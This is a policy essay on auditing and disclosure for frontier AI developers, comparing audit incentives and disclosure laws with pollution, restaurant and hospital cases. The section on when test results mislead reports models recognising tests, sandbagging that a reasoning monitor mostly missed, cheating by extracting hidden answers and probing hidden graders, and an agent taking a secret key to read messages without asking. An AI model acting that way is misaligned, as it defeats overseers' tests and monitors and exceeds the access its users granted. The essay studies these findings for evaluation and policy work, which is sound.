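This is mainly a compliance audit, so it shares the weakness that the developer writes the standard it has to meet. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the framework to cover many subjects, including the security of unreleased models, incident response and the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. An auditor who examined those after an event like the Hugging Face breach would cover several subjects that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded.

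The independence rules are weaker than they look. They stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. Suppose a client brings an auditor $1 million in profit a year, and a critical report makes it 40 percentage points more likely that the client will leave. If the relationship would otherwise have lasted five more years, the auditor's expected loss from writing the report is:

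0.4 × 5 × $1 million = $2 million

The contract complies with the rule because the fee for this year's audit does not depend on the result, but the auditor still has a $2 million incentive to be lenient.

SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53 would both have required outside checks. Early versions of two other California bills were meant to build a market for audits. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 proposal for SB 813 offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body approved by the attorney general certified their models. That would give companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 text of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

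The July version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could block Illinois's audits, but the minimum federal standard in Trahan's later outline would probably allow them.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to have private auditors measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. As in Illinois, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

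They worked with the state regulator and 473 factories, of which they randomly chose 233 for the new system. It had four main parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the same emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

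The old audit system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, low enough for the factory to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. This suggests that the same people will report differently when their incentives change. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

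The experiment tested the changes mostly as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks or the new way of paying auditors. It also took place under a regulator that could punish the worst offenders, and a factory that expected no consequences would have had little reason to clean up after an honest report.

### What would work with few auditors and few clients

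The most obvious difference between frontier AI and Gujarat's factories is that frontier AI has fewer companies to audit and fewer potential auditors. Only a handful of developers will meet Illinois's revenue and computing thresholds, and few organisations can judge whether a frontier developer's safety work is adequate.

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy, because it works with any number of clients. Developers could pay a levy, which a public body would use to pay auditors at a fixed rate. Illinois will collect fees and assessments from large developers from 2027, and could collect the levy the same way. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. METR refuses payment from developers for assessments like the one at OpenAI, although it accepts free access to their models.

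Random assignment would be harder. Suppose there are five qualified auditors and six developers, and each auditor has recent ties to three of the developers. On average, only two or three auditors would be eligible to audit any one developer, so the company could often guess which auditor it would get. If evaluators may not work at two rival companies at once, as the companies' negotiators have discussed, the six developers would need six separate teams in any year when all the audits overlapped. Without a lottery, a public body could still choose the auditor and require a change every few years. That would remove most of the $2 million incentive in the example above, because an auditor could not lose the client by criticising it.

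Re-checks could work for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could rerun an automated test on a stored copy of the model, confirm test dates from the company's logs, or trace another random sample of messages. These tasks need less expertise than a full audit, so the second team could come from a university or a government institute. But a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate can't be checked the way a pollution reading can, by measuring the same chimney again. Two experts can honestly disagree, and a bonus for agreement would lead auditors to guess each other's answers.

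Gujarat's regulator could also look for patterns across hundreds of factories. Many readings just under the limit were a sign of cheating that no single audit would have revealed. Six AI audits a year are too few to reveal such a pattern or to support a randomised experiment on the auditors. A regulator would instead have to examine individual audits in depth. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

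The power to disqualify auditors would be hard to use in a small market. If a state relied on five auditors and disqualified one for a bad report, the other four would have to take on its clients, and the state might hesitate to disqualify a second. Training more auditors would relieve the shortage and also make the threat of disqualification credible. Until then, Illinois could get much of the benefit of the Gujarat reforms by choosing the auditor itself, paying from a common pool, and having a second team repeat the checks that have a definite answer.

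## When test results do not measure the risk

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test properly and reported the result honestly, but the result may still mislead readers about the danger. The test may not bring out everything the model can do. The result may depend on how the testers scored it, or come from a small study of models that developers have since replaced. Even an accurate measurement of what a model can do doesn't give the probability that somebody will use it to cause harm.

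### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer or train it further on similar tasks. A determined attacker might do all of these, so a test with little elicitation can understate what the attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason.

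Safety training can also make test scores understate a model's capabilities, because refusals normally earn no credit. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, well below OpenAI's 80% warning threshold. When OpenAI also counted Astra's 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

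The true figure probably lies between the two, since Astra may not have known all 16 answers. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would narrow the range. Developers can provide one. METR (2026), for example, received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI published both scores and used the higher one. With the higher scores, Astra passed the warning threshold on three of four tests of whether it could help novices, and OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological risk. If OpenAI had counted refusals as wrong answers, Astra would have passed the threshold on two tests at most.

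Developers should report both scores, along with the version they tested, its tools and its working time. They should also say whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If doubling a model's working time raised its score from 40% to 50%, doubling the time again might raise the score further.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and tended to misbehave less when they wrote this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous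 capabilities before release.

Developers published several measurements in 2026. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Test | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same simulation | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
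| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, same effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behaviour tests | About 29% |

The OpenAI and Apollo figures count awareness that the model expressed in its written reasoning. Anthropic's figure comes from the model's internal activity, so it isn't directly comparable. Apollo caught Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days, so Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

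Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If it recognised 95% of tests, they would measure 0.1%, and the model would look 20 times safer than it is.

One way to check for this problem is to look only at runs in which the model showed no awareness of being tested. OpenAI did this for its coding simulation, in which Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so the models' stated awareness of testing doesn't explain Astra's better record.

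The check can miss awareness that is not put into words. Anthropic says awareness in Claude Mythos 5 is significant and "not always verbalized". For Mythos Preview, the unofficial summary reports clear signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, but it was put into words in only 1.1%, so somebody who read only the model's words would have missed about six out of seven cases.

Anthropic has also tried suppressing the internal activity associated with the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model may therefore be easier to misuse outside tests. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it might be as careful with real users as it is in tests.

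Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to plant harmful code in open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, it is less dangerous than these results suggest.

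AISI's findings also show how much a result can depend on the situation testers choose. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test based on the Hugging Face breach, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test used two planted targets. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the system card to say that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

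A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

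These results make it harder to claim that a new model is safer because testers saw less misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating and concealment. It warned that it might worry more if later models showed much less of this, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra then showed less misbehaviour and was harder to monitor. Better training could explain the improvement, and OpenAI has some evidence that it does, but the drop in detected failures can't by itself show whether Astra behaves better or is better at avoiding detection.

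A developer should therefore publish how often the model showed awareness of being tested, in its words and its internal activity, and give separate results for runs with and without that awareness. It should also report how well its monitors catch sandbagging when a model is instructed to hide it.

### How the scoring rule can decide the answer

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates of the model's "50% time horizon" from the same set of runs. The horizon is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure how long the model can run. A model might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

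METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model completes about 91% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of forty-hour tasks.

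GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted partial work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade the work.

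| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

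If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model succeeded honestly, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success instead measures how often the model got the required result by any means, which may matter to someone worried about hacking but is weak evidence of whether the model could do weeks of honest research.

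Anthropic dealt with a smaller version of this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the model had reached some answers on a web-research benchmark in unintended ways. In one set-up, Anthropic marked three of these answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In another, it blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 problems, and the model still got eight right. That suggests counting every shortcut as a failure can understate ability considerably, although a rerun helps only if the model doesn't find a new way to cheat.

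A headline giving only one of METR's estimates would have misled readers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Adding the usual confidence interval wouldn't have solved the problem, because it covers uncertainty under one scoring rule but not uncertainty about which rule to use. An earlier METR estimate, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR was able to use that range in judging the model a low-risk improvement.

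METR had to rely on other evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own information. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

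Testers should choose a scoring rule before they see the results, then also publish the result under every other reasonable rule. They should report how many runs involved cheating, on which tasks, and what instructions the model had, since METR believes a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. If a decision would be the same under every rule, the disagreement about scoring doesn't affect it.

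### A small trial of older models

A benchmark can show that a model knows a lot about virology, but not whether a beginner with the model could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

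Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without human guidance, and the AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

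The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost identical.

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

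By Bayes' rule, a negative result from such a trial should change someone's mind only a little. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it has no effect. The trial will find no significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95% of the time if it has no effect. After hearing only that the difference wasn't significant, the official should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the two possibilities were instead a tripling and no effect, the probability of a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%.

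Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Given their data and assumptions, there was about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. Other results also point to a modest benefit. The AI group got further on 21 of 22 measured steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

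None of this shows that the models were dangerous. The intervals are consistent with the models providing no benefit, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so completing every task would not show that a participant could make a virus from scratch.

The trial doesn't show that newer models are safe either. It tested models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and ended six months before the results appeared in February 2026. People may also have become better at using AI, and developers have built specialised biology tools that make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues say the trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

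Higher benchmark scores since then don't show whether newer models would help beginners more. In September 2026, Astra scored 55.78% on a test of virology troubleshooting on which human experts averaged 22.1%. But models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks when the trial began, and the beginners who used them still struggled. The DNA task was especially difficult because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. If newer models have fixed those errors, beginners could improve a lot, but only another trial would show it.

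Anyone reporting such a trial should give the models' names, the test dates, the full uncertainty interval and the smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected. They should also list the steps the trial left out. Repeating the same tasks with each generation of models would let officials see whether the benefit was growing.

### From capability to the probability of harm

OpenAI classifies Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Neither condition accounts for how many people want to attack such systems, whether they can get the model's help, or how well their targets can defend themselves.

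A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

extra successful attacks = attackers × share who get the model's help × increase in their chance of a working attack × share of working attacks that defences miss

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to attack a power grid. A model's help raises each person's chance of developing a working attack from 1% to 4%. The model is the same in every row of the table.

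| Situation | Attackers who get help | Working attacks that defences miss | Extra successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filters, strong defences | 50 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Strong filters, weak defences | 50 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Weak filters, strong defences | 500 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Stolen model, strong defences | 1,000 | 10% | 3 |
| Stolen model, weak defences | 1,000 | 50% | 15 |

The number of extra attacks varies a hundredfold even though the model's capability stays the same. The model could also help the grid's engineers find and repair flaws, which would reduce the number of attacks that succeed. The factors may also affect each other, since skilled attackers are probably better at getting past the filters and may need less help once they do.

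A developer that reports only a model's capability leaves out most of what readers need to estimate its risk. This can lead them to overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it. A model rated "Critical" that only a few vetted defenders can use may pose less risk than a less capable model that anyone can download and modify.

Some harm doesn't require an attacker, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.063%. At the same rate, 10 million real tasks would produce about 6,300 such events, most of them not catastrophic. In one case, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI warns that its simulation doesn't directly measure the safety of outside use, because customers give the model different work.

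Real users can also reveal problems that benchmarks miss. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

To connect capability with risk, a developer should disclose who can use the model, how well its safeguards withstood attack and how much effort the testers put in. The developer should also state its assumptions about attackers and defences, and give a range for the resulting risk. The estimates will often be rough, but readers need to know the assumptions to be able to challenge them.

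### When to rely on a reported result

It takes less evidence to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't. If a model does a dangerous task under realistic conditions without cheating, extra elicitation won't make that ability disappear. A failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Officials can also take cheap precautions on weak evidence, as OpenAI did when it counted Astra's refusals as correct answers. Before relying on a result to remove a safeguard or to decide that a model doesn't need one, a policymaker should check that:

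1. The testers used the model that people will use, or one at least as capable, and no later change has made the result out of date.
2. They tried about as hard as a capable attacker would, and more effort had stopped improving the score.
3. The conclusion stays the same however they count refusals and cheating.
4. The model rarely recognised the test, or the conclusion still holds after allowing for awareness that it didn't express.
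5. The test could reliably have detected an ability or effect large enough to change the decision.
6. The decision would be the same at both ends of the uncertainty range.
7. The tasks resemble the real danger, and the testers say which steps they left out.
8. A separate estimate covers access, attackers, defences and how much people will use the model.
9. Somebody independent has checked the underlying records.

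## What readers do with disclosed information

Even a careful, accurate test result may not help the people who read it. In other industries, readers have often ignored the information that companies had to publish, misunderstood it, or had no way to use it. Some disclosure laws have changed what companies do, though not always for the better.

### The chain from disclosure to action

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen policies that make organisations publish specific facts, from car rollover ratings to lists of workplace chemicals. They describe an "action cycle", which for a disclosure law runs roughly as follows:

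1. An organisation publishes information because the law requires it.
2. Readers receive the information and understand it.
3. They change a decision, such as what to buy or where to invest.
4. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason.
5. It improves its product or practice in the way legislators wanted.

Fung and his co-authors say that a disclosure policy has effects once readers change their decisions, but is effective only if the disclosing organisation's response also advances the policy's aim. Suppose a bank reads a worrying model report and switches to another developer. The disclosure has had an effect, but safety does not improve if the first developer assumes it lost the contract on price and offers a discount.

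Whether readers use information depends on its value to them, how well it fits the way they already make decisions, and whether they can understand it. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window does well on all three if diners have other restaurants to choose from. The safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals do badly. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the sheets' contents, and even a worker who understands everything may be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use another chemical.

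Frontier AI reports are more like the chemical sheets than the restaurant grades. A customer choosing a coding model has little reason to open Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report.

### Who reads AI disclosures, and what they could decide

The California Report by Bommasani and colleagues predicts that transparency will help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better decisions. Several smaller groups may matter more, because they understand the documents better or have more power over developers.

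| Reader | Decision the reader could change | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Whether to pass, amend or repeal a rule | Incidents and trends across all developers |
| Regulators | Which company to investigate, and what to demand from it | Full test records and departures from the company's own framework |
| Researchers | Which dangers and safeguards to study | Methods and failures in enough detail to repeat the work |
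| Insurers | Whether to cover losses caused by AI, and at what price | Incidents per million runs, and what they cost |
| Investors | Whether to fund a developer, and at what valuation | Signs of future lawsuits, bans or delays |
| Business customers | Which model to buy, and how much access to give it | How often the model's agents exceed their instructions |
| Rival developers | Which safeguards to copy and which flaws to look for | Technical accounts of failures and repairs |

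Customers have less reason than other readers to read disclosures about catastrophic risks, but they should care about some of the behaviour those disclosures describe. An agent that takes an access key without asking, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, threatens the customer's systems first. Disclosures about agents that act without permission may therefore affect sales more than disclosures about biological weapons.

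Insurers could make customers care more. Suppose a company wants $50 million of cover against damage by its AI agents. Ignoring administrative costs and profit, the insurer's premium is:

premium = chance of a claim × payout

If the chance of a full claim on a $50 million policy is 2% a year with one developer's agents and 1% with another's, the annual premiums are $1 million and $500,000. The customer saves $500,000 a year by choosing the safer developer, even if none of its staff have read a system card. To set those premiums, the insurer needs reliable incident rates, which current law doesn't require developers to publish. Insurance is also less useful for the largest risks. The policy pays at most $50 million whether the damage is $60 million or $60 billion, so the premium mostly reflects ordinary accidents.

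Some disclosures change little because their readers already know the fact and don't mind. California requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor quoted in Nebhnani's *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, points out that this may have little effect on people who were looking for an AI companion.

### Toxic pollution: investors read the numbers

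After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress made American factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The law set no limits on emissions. The government published the first figures, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989.

In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out, relative to what the wider market's movements would have predicted. Investors may have seen high emissions as a sign of future lawsuits, clean-up costs or regulation. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

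Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over about a decade. The whole decline can't be attributed to the inventory, because other environmental laws became stricter during the same period. The factories also reported their own figures. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) point out in *Transparency Policies* that nobody systematically audited the reports, so their accuracy and completeness were unknown.

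In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions that factories reported. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large sets of measurements, the share of numbers that begin with each digit falls steadily from about 30% for 1 to under 5% for 9. Factories' reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some factories were reporting inaccurately.

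The pollution inventory resembles frontier AI disclosure in that the harm falls mainly on people who aren't the company's customers, the company produces the figures, and investors can punish bad news. But regulators can put an air monitor outside a factory's fence, and they have no comparable instrument for an unreleased model. Investors could also rank factories by the weight of chemicals released. That measure was crude because it ignored how toxic the chemicals were and how many people breathed them, but AI developers don't yet publish any common measure of catastrophic risk.

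### Restaurant grades: the health benefit that faded

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants letter grades, based on hygiene inspections, to display in their windows. Some cities in the county took longer to require restaurants to display them.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) examined the effects of restaurant hygiene grades using inspection records, hospital admissions across California and tax data for 13,544 restaurants. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the grades, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California, after adjusting for trends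 in other digestive disorders.

The health result was a standard argument for simple disclosure until Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They had planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a new grading system around Seattle, but admissions varied too much for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been so different, they collected 26 years of its hospital data instead of five, along with decades of infection reports.

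The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state, including Los Angeles, before restaurant grading began. Contaminated eggs were the most likely cause. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and because the north had largely escaped the outbreak, the decline that followed it in Los Angeles looked like a benefit of grading. Neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, is a better comparison.

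| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and his co-authors also ran a placebo test, which applies the same statistical method to places where nothing changed. The test should have found no effect, but it found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about a quarter in the rest of Southern California, almost the same as the estimate for Los Angeles.

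In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their original conclusion. They report that the fall in Los Angeles is clear compared with central and northern California but not with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Restaurant chains, for example, could have cleaned up all their branches. But salmonella had been falling since the mid-1990s, and in 1998 it fell by 41% in Orange County and 20% in Los Angeles. A spillover would have to be larger than the direct effect to explain that difference.

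The reanalysis doesn't rule out that the grades improved health. An earlier version of the work by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reports that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. The researchers did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that customers and restaurants responded still stands, but the evidence that fewer people became ill as a result is weak. *Full Disclosure* used the grades as a model of good policy, but it distinguishes between a policy that changes behavior and one that achieves its goal, and grading may have done only the first.

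Customers seem to respond more to a warning when they see it while making a decision. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

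But higher grades don't always mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors became more lenient, and Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a poor model for disclosure about frontier AI. A diner can reduce her own risk of food poisoning by choosing a restaurant with an A over one with a C, but a customer who chooses a careful AI developer is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a careless one.

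The 20% finding is a better guide to how legislators use evidence. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and his co-authors identified. People repeated the number much faster than they checked it, and the same could happen with a single benchmark score in a debate about AI.

### Hospital report cards: better numbers, sicker patients worse off

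In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years.

A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are should remove the reason to refuse them, but doctors can see signs of danger that the formula leaves out. In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 100 healthier patients and 50 sicker ones. Surgery kills 1% of the healthier patients and 10% of the sicker ones, but 20% of the sicker ones die without it.

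| | Operates on everyone | Refuses the sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 6 out of 150 | 1 out of 100 |
| Unadjusted death rate for surgery | 4% | 1% |
| Deaths among patients it refused | 0 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 6 | 11 |

David Dranove and three co-authors looked for this behaviour in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used national data on elderly patients to compare the two states with the rest of the country before and after the report cards. They studied all heart attack patients as well as surgery patients, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack.

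After the report cards were introduced, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. Hospital care for these patients in the year before the operation had cost about 4 to 5% less than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. The cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals. On balance, however, spending rose and patients did worse, especially the sicker ones, and the researchers concluded that the cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run. But Eric Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that elderly New Yorkers had not lost access to bypass surgery and that results there had improved faster than the national average.

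AI developers can also choose what counts in their results. A developer could test thoroughly for the dangers on which its model does well and lightly for the rest. It could also improve its published record by keeping its riskiest model for internal use. Hospitals could at least use years of data on deaths to adjust for differences between patients. Nobody has comparable data for adjusting AI test results, so selective reporting should be harder to detect.

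### What separates success from failure

In these cases, companies responded when readers could compare them and affect their income. Whether the response helped depended on how closely the published number tracked the real aim. Factories could reduce their reported tonnage without reducing the danger to their neighbours by the same amount, and hospitals could improve their death rates by turning patients away. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned that health insurers might do something similar to get better grades (Stanford GSB, 2005).

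*Transparency Policies* lists six conditions under which disclosure works best. Frontier AI meets few of them fully.

| Condition | How well frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| Missing information contributes to the problem, and somebody could supply it | Partly. Developers have unpublished results, but nobody can yet measure some of the risks |
| People agree on how to measure improvement | Poorly. Developers use different tests and thresholds |
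| A practical message can convey the risk | Poorly for the public, better for specialists |
| Readers want to use the information and are able to | It varies. Regulators and insurers are better placed than most customers |
| Disclosers can reduce the risk | Well. Developers can add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release |
| It is acceptable to protect some people more than others | No, for a catastrophe that would also harm people who chose a careful developer |

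Agreement on measurement may be the easiest condition to improve. If all developers ran the same test and reported how often their agents exceeded their authority, an insurer or a business customer could compare the developers. But developers would then have a reason to train their models for that test, so somebody would need to change it regularly and check the results against real incidents.

### Three gaps in the laws on AI training data

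In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three ways AI disclosure laws fall short. They focus on training data, and especially on California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book, but AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of the training data, including whether it contains any copyrighted material. Google responded with a brief statement, covering services from advertising to Gemini, that its data may include such material. Shen and her co-authors say that the novelist would need "membership access", the ability to ask whether a particular document is in the training data. No current policy requires developers to provide it.

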